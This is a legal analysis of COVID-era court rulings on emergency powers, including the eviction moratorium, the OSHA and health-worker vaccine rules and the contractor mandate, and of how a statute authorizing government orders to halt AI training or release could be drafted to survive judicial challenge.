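# COVID-era rulings against emergency powers and how to write an AI halt law that survives in court

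## How US courts review emergency orders, and what an AI halt order would be

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials used emergency powers to stop evictions, require vaccination, close businesses and cancel student debt. Between 2020 and 2023, courts struck down several of these measures. The judges mostly accepted that the virus was dangerous, but they found that the law behind the measure either did not clearly grant the power the official had used or granted it without limits. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) project quickly would face the same difficulty. Unless a legislature had already passed a law for that purpose, the government would have to stretch one written for something else.

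### What a halt order would stop

A halt order is a government order requiring a company to stop training, running or releasing an AI system. It may be based on a halt statute, which is a law a legislature passes in advance that expressly allows such orders or imposes a halt itself. Otherwise, it is an improvised order, meaning an emergency order based on an older or more general law that doesn't mention the measure.

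An AI halt order could target training, internal use, release or continued operation. Training is the long computing run that produces a model. Internal use is when a company runs a finished model for its own purposes, such as writing code. An order against release would keep the model from customers and the public, and an order against continued operation would switch off a system that people already use.

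A statute can easily cover one of these and miss the rest. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, that 2025 Senate bill would forbid anyone to "deploy" an advanced AI system unless its developer complies with a federal program, and deploying includes selling, giving access and open-source release. That wording does not clearly cover a training run. Two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). That language best fits a system that is already running. The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House's *Frontier Act* lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, which is the safer way to draft.

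Some mistakes also do more harm than others. When a court lifts a training halt after ten weeks, the company has lost ten weeks, but if a court lifts a release halt and the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), no later order can undo the publication.

### Where the power comes from

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, so an agency head who concludes that an AI system is dangerous can order it shut down only if a statute authorizes the order. States have a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, known as the police power, and need no grant from Congress to use it. State constitutions and statutes divide that power between the governor and the legislature. A dispute over a governor's emergency order therefore usually depends on what powers the legislature delegated and on what terms, which differ from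 state to state. Federal law can also override a state's order, and a company may be able to avoid one by moving a training run to a data center in another state.

Opponents of an order have two main arguments: that the statute does not authorize it, and that the Constitution forbids it even if the statute does. Judges generally consider the statutory argument first. If a court finds that the statute does not authorize the order, Congress can pass a clearer law. New wording will not save a measure that the Constitution forbids, although Congress can replace a law that gave an official too much discretion with one that sets tighter limits.

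The statutory argument often decides the whole case. In the Supreme Court's tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime and relied only on a 1977 emergency statute. Once the Court held that the statute did not authorize tariffs, the government had no other legal basis for them.

### The steel seizure of 1952

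The classic example of an emergency measure with no statute behind it is President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War, which the Supreme Court reviewed in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's mills and keep them running. Truman reported this to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. On April 30 a district judge forbade him to continue the seizure, but the court of appeals suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court heard argument on May 12 and 13 and ruled for the companies on June 2, fifty-five days after the seizure.

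The government defended Truman's seizure by citing the President's constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief, and the danger that even a brief strike would pose to the nation. It did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure. Two statutes let a President take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that he had not met them, and it called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, did not dispute the danger. He wrote that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress could have authorized such a seizure, but it had considered doing so for strikes in 1947 and refused.

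Lawyers now make more use of the separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, which sorts a President's actions by what Congress has done about the subject:

- **Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication.** The President's power is at its maximum, and anyone attacking the act carries a heavy burden. A halt order under a halt statute would belong here.
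- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The President must rely on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome, he thought, would depend more on events than on abstract theory.
- **The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress.** The President's power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

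Jackson put the seizure in the last group. Congress had already provided for the seizure of plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders, for the condemnation of property, and for an 80-day injunction against strikes that threatened the nation. Truman had used none of these. It follows that a partial law can leave a President worse off than no law. Suppose Congress let an agency delay the release of a model for 90 days and went no further. A President who then stopped a training run on his own authority would be acting where Congress had already picked its tool. (A bill that merely dies in committee says much less about the will of Congress than the amendment of 1947, which Congress turned down while writing a whole scheme for strikes.)

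*Youngstown* is less absolute than Black's opinion makes it look. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had laid down procedures for such a crisis; without them, he wrote, the President's power to act would depend on how grave the situation was. Justice Harold Burton left open what a President could do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Three dissenters would have upheld the seizure, in large part as a means of carrying out defense programs that Congress had enacted and funded. These opinions would give a President some support for halting an AI system that was attacking the power grid, but much less for acting on worries about what next year's model might do.

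Jackson opposed any unwritten emergency power. He suspected that such powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and he pointed to Germany between the wars, where governments suspended constitutional rights more than 250 times in 13 years. In France and Britain, by contrast, parliament granted emergency powers and could end them. He concluded that someone other than the executive who uses such powers must control them.

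Unlike Truman, federal officials in the COVID cases seldom claimed power directly from the Constitution. They argued that Congress had authorized their actions by statute, and the dispute was over whether it had. An agency's loss on that question is final, because the agency has no constitutional powers of its own.

### How a challenge proceeds

A challenger must first have standing, which means showing that the order causes it a concrete injury. The company that receives a halt order could easily show this. Its cloud provider, its business customers or a state might qualify too. In the tariff litigation, two small businesses brought one suit, and five small businesses and twelve states brought another. The usual defendant is the official who carries out the order, as Sawyer was. The two small businesses won an injunction in the federal district court in Washington, but the Supreme Court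 ordered their case dismissed because the district court had no jurisdiction. A halt statute can prevent disputes over jurisdiction by naming the court that will hear challenges.

A final ruling may take years, so the parties first dispute what happens in the meantime. A preliminary injunction orders the government to hold off while the case continues. A stay suspends a rule or a lower court's order. To obtain either, a party generally has to show that it is likely to win the case and that it will otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment can repair. The steel companies showed such harm even though the government said they could claim money afterwards, because the Supreme Court thought the damage to a going business might be impossible to measure. An AI company would argue that the damage from losing months to a competitor is also impossible to measure.

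These interim rulings can block an order, revive it and block it again. Somin's *A Major Question of Power* traces this for the federal rule of November 5, 2021, which told large employers to have their workers vaccinated, or masked and tested. A court of appeals in the South stayed the rule. Because several circuits had cases against it, a statute required a lottery to choose one court for all the suits. The lottery chose a different court of appeals, which lifted the stay on December 17. On January 13, 2022, ten weeks after the rule was issued, the Supreme Court blocked it again in an unsigned opinion.

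That last ruling came from the emergency docket, also called the shadow docket, where the Court handles urgent requests. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026) describes the usual procedure as short briefs, a thin factual record, no oral argument, and often an order with no reasons. The Court did hear oral argument in the vaccine cases. Somin, a law professor, agreed with the result in the employer case but thought haste had led the majority to rely partly on the wrong reasons and overlook a stronger argument.

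"Likely to succeed" is a prediction about how the case will end, and the Court can change its mind after full argument. The rulings on the eviction moratorium (2021) and the vaccine rules (2022) were preliminary rulings of this kind. Those on student debt (2023) and tariffs (2026) were final judgments, so they are stronger evidence of what the law is. *Youngstown* also reached the Court at the preliminary stage, but the Justices, unusually, chose to issue a final ruling on the question.

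In practice the gap is narrower. The Congressional Research Service points out that an interim ruling may be the last one that matters, because the events in dispute are over before a final judgment arrives. The Supreme Court also said in a 2025 ruling, quoted in NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge*, that interim orders "are not conclusive as to the merits" but should inform how judges use their discretion in similar cases. The law professor Steve Vladeck found the Court's reasons unpersuasive in *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, but lower courts must still follow the ruling.

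The federal government has done well on this docket lately. According to a count cited by the Congressional Research Service, the second Trump administration filed thirty emergency requests between January 20 and November 6, 2025, and the Court granted twenty-four. The administration may have picked its strongest cases, but a company that persuaded a district judge to lift a federal halt order still could not count on the order staying lifted.

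### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

Until 2025, a single district judge could block a federal policy for the whole country. *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) arose from three such injunctions against President Trump's order on birthright citizenship. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that federal judges probably have no authority to issue them. The Judiciary Act of 1789 gave federal courts the kinds of remedy that English courts of equity used at the time, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett found nothing like a universal injunction among them. A judge may still give complete relief to the parties who sued, but others may benefit only incidentally, as when an order to turn down one neighbor's music makes the whole street quieter.

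The Court left open several other routes to a nationwide block. Plaintiffs can bring a class action on behalf of everyone the policy affects. States can argue that only a nationwide order would give them complete relief. The Court also did not decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies act and how courts review them, lets a judge cancel an agency's action for everyone. The APA applies to agencies but not to the President, so who signs a halt order can affect the remedies its opponents may seek.

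Sohoni (2026) considers the effect of *CASA* hard to estimate, partly because many lower courts were already narrowing their injunctions before the ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in about the five months before the ruling and 16 new ones in the year after. It suggests other causes for the drop besides *CASA*, including a slower pace of executive orders. Several lower courts have refused to extend the ruling to class actions or to the APA.

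The change probably matters less for an AI halt than it would have for the employer vaccine rule, which covered some 84 million workers. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, and each can afford its own lawsuit. A single company's win would be awkward, because it could resume training while its rivals were still under the order, and they would be in court within days. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring in *CASA*, expected the Supreme Court to keep deciding whether major federal measures apply while litigation continues, usually with one answer for the whole country.

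### The questions a court asks

Judges have no fixed checklist, and a case can end at any step. For a halt order the questions would run roughly as follows.

1. Do the words of the statute cover this measure, for instance stopping a training run?
2. Did the legislature give the power to this agency, and for this kind of danger?
3. Is the power so large that the court will insist on clear authorization from Congress? (This is the major questions doctrine.)
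4. If the statute is for emergencies, has the event that triggers it happened, and does it allow this particular response?
5. Did the legislature set adequate limits on the official's discretion, as the nondelegation doctrine requires?
6. Did the official follow the required procedure, and is the order still within its time limit?
7. How far should the court trust the government's judgment of the danger, and for how long?
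8. If the order stands, does the government owe the company compensation?

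## Why the eviction moratorium fell, and how to write the power into the text

The federal eviction moratorium fell because the statute behind it did not cover evictions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed the moratorium in September 2020 under a 1944 law on communicable disease. Six U.S. Supreme Court Justices ended it in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). The law listed measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Justices did not believe it also let the CDC intervene in the relationship between landlords and tenants.

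### From Congress's moratorium to the CDC's

Congress itself wrote the first moratorium into the CARES Act, a relief law of March 2020. The moratorium stopped evictions for 120 days, but only at properties that took part in federal assistance programs or had federally backed loans. It expired in July 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

The CDC then acted on its own authority. Its *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions To Prevent the Further Spread of COVID-19* (2020) applied to rented homes across the country, except where a state or local moratorium protected tenants at least as well. To qualify, tenants had to declare under penalty of perjury that they met an income test, could not pay the full rent and would probably end up homeless or in crowded housing. They still owed the rent. Landlords who broke the order risked a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. The CDC reasoned that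 evicted people move in with others and spread the virus there. It cited a survey in which 32% of renters expected to move in with friends or family, and an estimate that people living with an infected person were six times more likely to catch the virus than other close contacts.

The order was due to expire on December 31, 2020. Congress extended it by one month, and the CDC then extended it three times, finally to July 31, 2021.

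Property managers and realtor associations from Alabama and Georgia had sued to block the order in November 2020. On May 5, 2021, Judge Dabney Friedrich of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* that the CDC had no power to issue it. She therefore did not need to decide the plaintiffs' claim that the government had taken their property without paying for it. She canceled the order for everyone, then stayed her judgment while the government appealed.

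On June 29 the U.S. Supreme Court left that stay in place by five votes to four, so the moratorium continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh cast the deciding vote even though he agreed with the landlords about the law. The CDC planned to end the moratorium on July 31, and he thought the last few weeks would help officials hand out rental aid that Congress had already funded. He wrote that any extension beyond that date would need "clear and specific congressional authorization".

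Congress did not pass an extension, and the moratorium lapsed. Three days later the CDC issued a new one because the Delta variant was spreading fast. The CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions in Communities With Substantial or High Transmission* (2021) covered only counties where transmission was substantial or high, but on August 1 that meant more than 80% of counties. It was to run until October 3. President Biden expected a lawsuit and said, according to The Habitat Group, that the litigation would "probably give some additional time" to pay out rental aid.

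It gave 23 days. The landlords returned to the Supreme Court on August 20, and according to SCOTUSblog the Court ruled 6–3 for them on August 26, without oral argument. Kavanaugh and Chief Justice John Roberts both switched sides.

The CDC's moratorium was in force for most of a year, including most of the sixteen weeks after a judge found it unlawful, which might encourage an official considering an improvised AI halt. But it lasted that long because judges were willing to let it expire in an orderly way. They were no longer willing once the CDC reissued the order after four Justices had voted to lift the stay and a fifth had called the moratorium unlawful.

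### How the list limited the general words

The CDC relied on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act. The section names the Surgeon General, but the power later passed to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegated it to the CDC. The text, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, consists of two sentences:

- **The first sentence** authorizes the official "to make and enforce such regulations as in his judgment are necessary" to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states.
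- **The second sentence** starts with the words "For purposes of carrying out and enforcing such regulations". It then permits inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected or contaminated animals and articles, "and other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary".

The government argued that the first sentence alone allowed the CDC to impose an eviction ban if it judged one necessary to control the virus. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in four steps.

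1. The second sentence illustrates the kinds of measures Congress had in mind, so judges must read the two sentences together.
2. The listed measures all act directly on disease. They prevent its spread between states by "identifying, isolating, and destroying the disease itself".
3. An eviction ban acts much less directly. Some evicted tenants might move to another state, and some of those might be infected when they do.
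4. An eviction ban is therefore too different from the listed measures for the statute to cover it.

The majority never explained what "other measures" adds, and it dropped those words when it repeated the list. Lower courts had dealt with them directly. In March 2021, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied an old rule of interpretation called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", in *Tiger Lily, LLC v. HUD*. Under this rule, general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to the items before them, so "other measures" means measures like fumigation. Judge Friedrich used the same rule and added that if the first sentence already allowed anything the official thought necessary, Congress had no reason to list particular measures.

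The rule does not settle which similarity counts. Friedrich thought that any further measure had to target specific animals or articles that officials had found to be infected. The Sixth Circuit described the listed measures as intrusions on property to sanitize or dispose of infected matter. The Supreme Court's reading is broader and covers any measure that acts directly on the disease. An eviction ban fails under all three readings, but a requirement that travelers take a virus test might pass under the Supreme Court's (because it identifies the disease) and fail under Friedrich's (because a traveler is neither an animal nor an article).

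A federal judge in Florida also used the list to limit the CDC in a case about its cruise ship restrictions. According to a filing in the Liberty Justice Center's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2021), the judge went further and held that the CDC's broad reading would make section 361(a) an unconstitutional delegation.

The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned that, even if the text was ambiguous, the major questions doctrine required clear authorization for a power this large. The moratorium covered at least 80% of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental assistance, which the majority treated as a reasonable proxy for the moratorium's economic impact. Landlord-tenant law was also traditionally a matter for the states. In the 77 years since 1944, officials had seldom used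 section 361(a), and then mostly for measures such as quarantine or a 1975 ban on selling small turtles that carry salmonella.

The only limit the government could name on the power was that the CDC had to consider a measure necessary. The majority asked whether the CDC could then order free grocery delivery for the sick, or make companies supply free computers and internet access so that people could work from home.

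### The case for the CDC

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. He thought the plain meaning of the first sentence included eviction bans if they were necessary to stop a disease. Health officials had used such bans before Congress wrote the law. During an influenza outbreak in 1920, New York's health department told landlords not to remove sick tenants without its permission. In Breyer's view, the second sentence added to the CDC's powers by letting it act on personal property. He quoted one of the law's drafters, who had told a House subcommittee in 1944 that the sentence was meant to expressly authorize inspections and other enforcement steps.

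The wording supports Breyer better than the majority admitted. The second sentence lists ways of "carrying out and enforcing" regulations, and a list of ways to enforce a rule need not limit what the rule may require. Breyer's reading also gives the list a purpose, which weakens the argument that his reading makes it redundant. An agency with general rulemaking power might still want express permission before its inspectors enter a building or destroy someone's goods.

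The CDC's best argument was based on quarantine. Subsection (b) states that regulations under the section "shall not provide for" detaining people, except to control diseases that the President has specified. That restriction would be unnecessary unless subsection (a) already allowed detention. Detaining a person is nothing like fumigating a building, so if subsection (a) allows detention, the measures it lists cannot be the limit of the agency's power.

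The Sixth Circuit answered that subsection (a) deals with property and the later subsections with personal liberty. Friedrich pointed out that even the quarantine powers apply to particular people, those arriving from abroad or reasonably believed to carry an infection. That is a good reason not to stretch the quarantine powers to cover healthy tenants, but neither answer explains why Congress worded subsection (b) as a restriction.

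The CDC's argument from the one-month extension was weaker. The CDC claimed that Congress had approved its reading of section 361 by describing the order as "issued" under that section. In its final ruling of July 2021, the Sixth Circuit replied that Congress can make one unauthorized order lawful for a fixed period without changing the underlying statute. That seems right, since the extension only named the order and set a new end date. The same could happen to an AI halt. If Congress extended an improvised order for 30 days, companies would have to obey it for those 30 days, but the agency would gain no power to extend it again.

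The dispute over the wording alone was fairly close, and the majority overstated its case when it said it was "difficult to imagine" the landlords losing. The court of appeals in Washington had accepted the government's reading of the first sentence. But the CDC could not say where its power would end. A sense that evictions were not the CDC's business probably also counted against it. An expert named Wiley told Michigan Public (2022) that many federal judges felt intuitively that state and local governments should handle them.

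One of Breyer's two further objections was procedural. He argued that the Supreme Court should undo a lower court's stay only if that court has clearly erred, and he saw no clear error on a question that had divided the appeals courts. This is a fair criticism of how the majority acted.

His other objection was that the August order was much narrower than the old one and responded to a worse emergency. Fewer than 20% of counties would have met its criteria in late June, but more than 90% did by late August, when there were 150,000 new cases a day. The CDC also cited studies that traced more than 433,000 cases and 10,000 deaths to the lifting of state moratoria. None of this answered the majority's main point, because banning evictions in a single county is no more like fumigation than banning them everywhere. Narrowing an order can reduce concern about the size of a power, but neither a narrower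 order nor evidence of danger can supply a power that the statute leaves out. The majority called the public's strong interest in fighting the Delta variant "indisputable", but it cited the steel seizure case and told the government to go to Congress.

### Three ways to write the power

Someone drafting a halt statute can list the permitted acts, use a general phrase, or combine the two. The Court also requires "exceedingly clear language" before it will read a statute as significantly changing the government's power over private property, and an order to stop a training run would intrude heavily on a company's property. The sample clauses below empower a cabinet secretary and assume the statute defines "developer" and "covered model" elsewhere.

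A list could be as short as this:

> The Secretary may order a developer to suspend a training run of a covered model, or not to begin one.

The clause names the act the Secretary wants to order, so a court would have little to interpret. But no general words follow the list, so a court would probably treat it as complete. A company could end its main training run, keep improving the finished model with smaller rounds of training, and argue that these are not "a training run". The Secretary also could not order a data center to cut off the computers unless the developer owned it. A longer list would close these gaps, but developers may change their methods faster than Congress amends the law.

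A general phrase avoids that problem and creates a worse one:

> The Secretary may take any measure that the Secretary considers necessary to prevent catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence.

A clause limited only by what the Secretary considers necessary is close to what the government said section 361(a) meant. A court would test it in the same way, by asking whether it would let the Secretary close university computer science departments or forbid stores to sell powerful graphics chips. The clause may look safer for the government than section 361(a) because it has no list to narrow it, but judges might demand clearer words before they let it support a training halt. They might also hold that Congress had handed over too much power. The Sixth Circuit warned that a power to do anything the CDC could think of would probably need more guidance from Congress than section 361(a) contained.

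A combined clause might read:

> The Secretary may order any person to suspend training of a covered model, cut off computing power used for that training, or take any other measure that directly stops it.

The general words in this clause state what the listed acts have in common, so a judge does not have to guess. They would cover an order to lock engineers out of the computers doing the training, but not a ban on hiring AI researchers, which would affect a training run only through a chain of later events, much as evictions affected the spread of the virus. Nor would they cover an order against releasing a finished model, which needs its own clause. Of the three clauses, this one best suits a halt statute because it names the main power explicitly and leaves some room for methods nobody has thought of yet.

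The list works only because it includes the most drastic power. Suppose a bill allowed the Secretary to "inspect facilities, test models, require security repairs and take other necessary measures". Its sponsors might prefer this wording because it sounds mild and is easier to pass, and rely on "other necessary measures" to cover a halt. A court would notice that every listed act lets the company keep working, so a halt would seem different in kind, as an eviction ban did next to fumigation. Adding "including but not limited to" would probably not help, because Friedrich accepted that the list in section 361(a) was not exhaustive but still limited the unlisted measures to the same kind as the listed ones.

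Where the power sits in the statute also matters. Congress gave quarantine its own subsections with their own conditions, and the judges who ruled against the CDC readily accepted that power. A halt statute could likewise put the power to stop training in one subsection and the powers to inspect and enforce in another. It should also state that the enforcement powers do not limit the power to halt. Section 361 lacks such a statement, which is why Breyer and the majority could read its list of measures in opposite ways.

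## Choosing the agency, and why one vaccine rule fell while another stood

On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked one federal vaccine rule and let another take effect. Neither statute's key words mentioned vaccination, but the agency behind the surviving rule was doing something close to its usual work, while the majority thought the other agency had acted outside its field. Anyone drafting a halt statute has to decide which agency should hold the power, and these two cases are the best guide to how much that choice matters.

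The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety rules within the Labor Department, wrote the rule for large employers. The rule for health workers came from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, an agency in the Department of Health and Human Services that runs federal health insurance programs for older people and people on low incomes. The table compares the two rules as described in the Supreme Court's *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) and the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report* on *Biden v. Missouri*.

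| | Employer rule (blocked, 6–3) | Health worker rule (allowed, 5–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory words | Emergency standards "necessary" to protect employees from "grave danger" due to harmful substances or agents, or to "new hazards" | Conditions the Secretary finds "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients |
| Past practice | Nine emergency standards before COVID-19, none this broad | Routine conditions on infection control and on staff qualifications and duties, none that went this far |
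| Hazard | Workers catching COVID-19 on the job | Staff infecting patients |
| Breadth | About 84 million workers, at employers of 100 or more in every industry | About 10 million workers, at facilities in the two programs |
| Exemptions | People who worked only remotely or only outdoors; masks and weekly tests instead, if the employer allowed it | Medical or religious reasons |
| Federal money | No link; fines of up to $136,532 for a willful violation | A condition of Medicare and Medicaid funding |

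The health worker rule was stricter for individuals because it did not offer masks and tests as an alternative, so a lighter burden on each worker cannot explain why the Court allowed it.

Seven of the nine Justices voted the same way on both rules. Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan would have allowed both. Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against both, and SCOTUSblog's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) lists those four as the dissenters in the health worker case. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh voted to block one rule and allow the other. Neither wrote separately, so their reasons have to come from the two unsigned majority opinions they joined.

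### Work hazards and hazards of daily life

The government accepted that OSHA could regulate only work-related dangers, but argued that catching COVID-19 at work was one. The majority replied that the virus was an occupational hazard in some jobs but not in most, since people also caught it at home, at school and at sports events. It compared the risk to crime and air pollution, and reasoned that if OSHA could regulate any danger people also face at work, it would have power over "the hazards of daily life".

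The rule's breadth made this problem worse. OSHA treated lifeguards the same as medics, and it estimated that only 9% of landscapers and groundskeepers would qualify for the outdoor exemption. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The OSHA Mandate Decision and the Sixth Circuit* reads the ruling as a ban on using the workplace as a proxy for protecting the whole country. President Biden's announcement supports that reading, because he presented the rule as part of a plan to get more Americans vaccinated.

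OSHA's record also hurt its case. Opponents had challenged six of its nine earlier emergency standards, and judges had upheld only one of the six in full. Somin infers that judges had always understood the emergency power as narrow. In his concurrence, Justice Gorsuch noted that the earlier standards dealt with dangers found mainly in workplaces, such as asbestos. He also quoted a brief the Labor Department had filed in federal court less than two years before, which said that the provision did "not authorize OSHA to issue sweeping health standards".

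Six cases are a small sample, and judges may have struck down an asbestos standard for reasons unrelated to viruses. The old brief is more damaging. An official who tells a court or a congressional committee that no existing law lets her agency stop a training run should expect challengers to quote her if the agency later tries to stop one.

The three dissenters thought the rule fit the statute well because a virus is a harmful agent and COVID-19 was a new hazard. They saw protecting employees from it as core to OSHA's mission. They compared the rule to OSHA's fire and sanitation standards, which address hazards that also exist outside the workplace. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, they also cited OSHA's estimate that the rule would save over 6,500 lives and prevent over 250,000 hospitalizations in six months. They accused the majority of acting outside its competence.

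The dissenters had the better textual argument. The statute requires a grave danger to employees, but it doesn't require that the danger be limited to the workplace. Somin agrees, but he would still have blocked the rule because he doubts that a danger people can so easily avoid is a "grave danger". By late 2021 any adult could get a free vaccine, and the government's lawyer conceded that OSHA had found a grave danger only to unvaccinated workers. The majority expressly took no position on whether the rule met the other conditions for an emergency standard.

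An AI company would find it hard to use Somin's argument against a halt order. If a model might help someone attack a water system, the people who drink the water have no free and simple way to protect themselves. The majority's argument would be a stronger objection to a halt order, because it concerns which agency is acting and applies no matter how serious the danger is.

### Which narrower rules would pass

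The majority said that OSHA could still issue targeted rules where a job or workplace posed a special danger, and gave as examples researchers who work with the virus and people in particularly crowded or cramped workplaces. The researchers are an easy case because their exposure comes from the job itself.

Crowded workplaces are a harder case, because a virus spreads through a packed meat plant in much the same way as through a packed school gym. A meatpacker therefore seems to face more of an everyday risk. The majority said the two dangers differ in "both degree and kind", but it did not explain how to tell when a difference of degree becomes one of kind. Somin asks whether a risk 10% greater at work would be enough, or 5%, or 2%.

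It is also unclear what a targeted rule could require. One of the majority's objections was that a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday", and that applies to meatpackers as much as to lifeguards. Somin believes a targeted vaccination rule could still be lawful. The health worker ruling supports his view, since five Justices accepted a requirement for equally permanent vaccination on the same day. OSHA did not test the question. Somin noted that, as of the summer of 2022, the administration had not tried to write a narrower rule.

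The distinction is therefore a poor dividing line, but it does show that an agency has to prove the setting it regulates makes the danger worse. Suppose OSHA ordered a company to stop training a model that might help terrorists build a biological weapon. The company's engineers would be in no more danger than anyone else, so the order would fail for the same reason as the vaccine rule. OSHA would have a much better case if an AI system that ran warehouse machinery kept injuring the staff. Those injuries would justify switching the system off in the warehouse, but they would be a weak basis for stopping the training of its successor at a data center.

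### Why the health worker rule survived

The majority in *Biden v. Missouri* said that the rule "fits neatly" within the statute. In some facilities, at least 35% of staff were unvaccinated. The Secretary had found that these workers could easily infect patients, for whom the virus was especially dangerous, and that some patients were avoiding care because they feared unvaccinated staff. These findings concerned patients' health and safety, which the statute required him to protect.

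The Secretary's past practice also supported the vaccine rule for health workers. He already set conditions on their qualifications and duties, and vaccination requirements were common in American health care. The majority admitted that he had never gone this far to control infection, but reasoned that he had never faced an infection problem of this size.

OSHA could have said the same. The Court held novelty against OSHA but not against the Secretary, apparently because his rule extended the kind of regulation he already did. Judges are more likely to see a lack of precedent as a warning sign when they already suspect that an agency has acted outside its field.

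Thomas's dissent used the argument that had defeated the eviction moratorium. The statute lists conditions a hospital must meet to take part in Medicare, such as providing 24-hour nursing and keeping clinical records, then adds a general phrase about health and safety. Thomas thought the phrase covered only administrative requirements like those listed. He wrote that a vaccination mandate was "plainly different in kind", and that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to authorize one. Somin answers that the nursing and record-keeping requirements also exist to protect patients, so vaccination serves the same purpose. His answer is fair, and it shows how much the outcome depends on whether a judge compares the requirements by their content or their purpose.

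In the other dissent, Alito objected that the agency had issued the rule without first inviting public comment, although vaccines had been widely available for ten months and the President had announced the rule two months earlier. The majority accepted that the coming winter was reason enough to hurry.

The health worker rule survived even though it rested on general words in an old statute, which is somewhat encouraging for an improvised order to stop an AI training run. But the rule closely matched the agency's stated task, followed a long record of similar conditions, and was tied to federal money. For an improvised order, the government would have trouble finding an agency whose stated task fits that closely, let alone one with the other two advantages.

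### The contractor mandate

A link to federal money did not reliably protect a vaccine mandate in court. A hospital that objected to vaccination could, at least in theory, stop taking Medicare patients. The government's own suppliers could likewise give up federal contracts, but the government mostly lost when it tried to impose a mandate on them.

In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to put a clause requiring vaccination into most new and renewed federal contracts. The clause covered people who worked on a contract and anyone who shared their workplace. Biden relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the President issue "policies and directives that the President considers necessary to carry out this subtitle". The law's stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of government purchasing. The White House budget office determined that vaccinated workers would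 miss fewer days, which would save money on contracts.

In the Eleventh Circuit's *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), Judge Britt Grant concluded that the President had probably exceeded his authority. She accepted that Congress could make vaccination a condition of federal contracts, and asked only whether it had done so. She read the act as letting the President direct how agencies use the powers it gives them. Under that reading, an agency may set standards for the product or service it buys, but not general health standards for a supplier's workforce. She also reasoned that the purpose clause explains why Congress wrote the other provisions but does not add to the powers they grant. Her opinion carries less weight because one of the other two judges agreed only with the result and the third would have held the mandate lawful.

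Other appeals courts reached the same result. The Sixth Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023) opens with a quotation from the steel seizure case. Morrison Foerster's *Sixth Circuit Follows Suit in Affirming Preliminary Injunction* (2023) reports that the judges called the mandate's scope "stunning" and held that the act does not authorize a rule that simply makes contractors more efficient. The Fifth Circuit objected that the mandate covered even employees whose only connection to a federal contract was working in a cubicle in the same building.

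The government's one win among these rulings was the Ninth Circuit's *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). Three judges held unanimously that the President had acted as a buyer choosing his suppliers, not as a regulator. They cited a long line of earlier orders under the same act, in which presidents had required contractors to follow wage and price guidelines, check their employees' immigration status and, in 2015, offer paid sick leave. Sick leave is no more closely tied to efficient purchasing than vaccination is, and a lawyer opposing the government admitted that some of the earlier orders were hard to reconcile with his position.

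The Ninth Circuit also compared the Procurement Act to the Medicare statute in *Biden v. Missouri*, since each lets an official impose what he finds or considers necessary. This was the weaker part of its opinion, because vaccination directly protects the health and safety of patients, which the Medicare statute names, but serves the Procurement Act's goals of economy and efficiency only by reducing sick days. Somin illustrates the problem with an imaginary rule that health workers must jog five miles every day because fitter staff give better care. He thinks such a rule might fail even under the Medicare statute.

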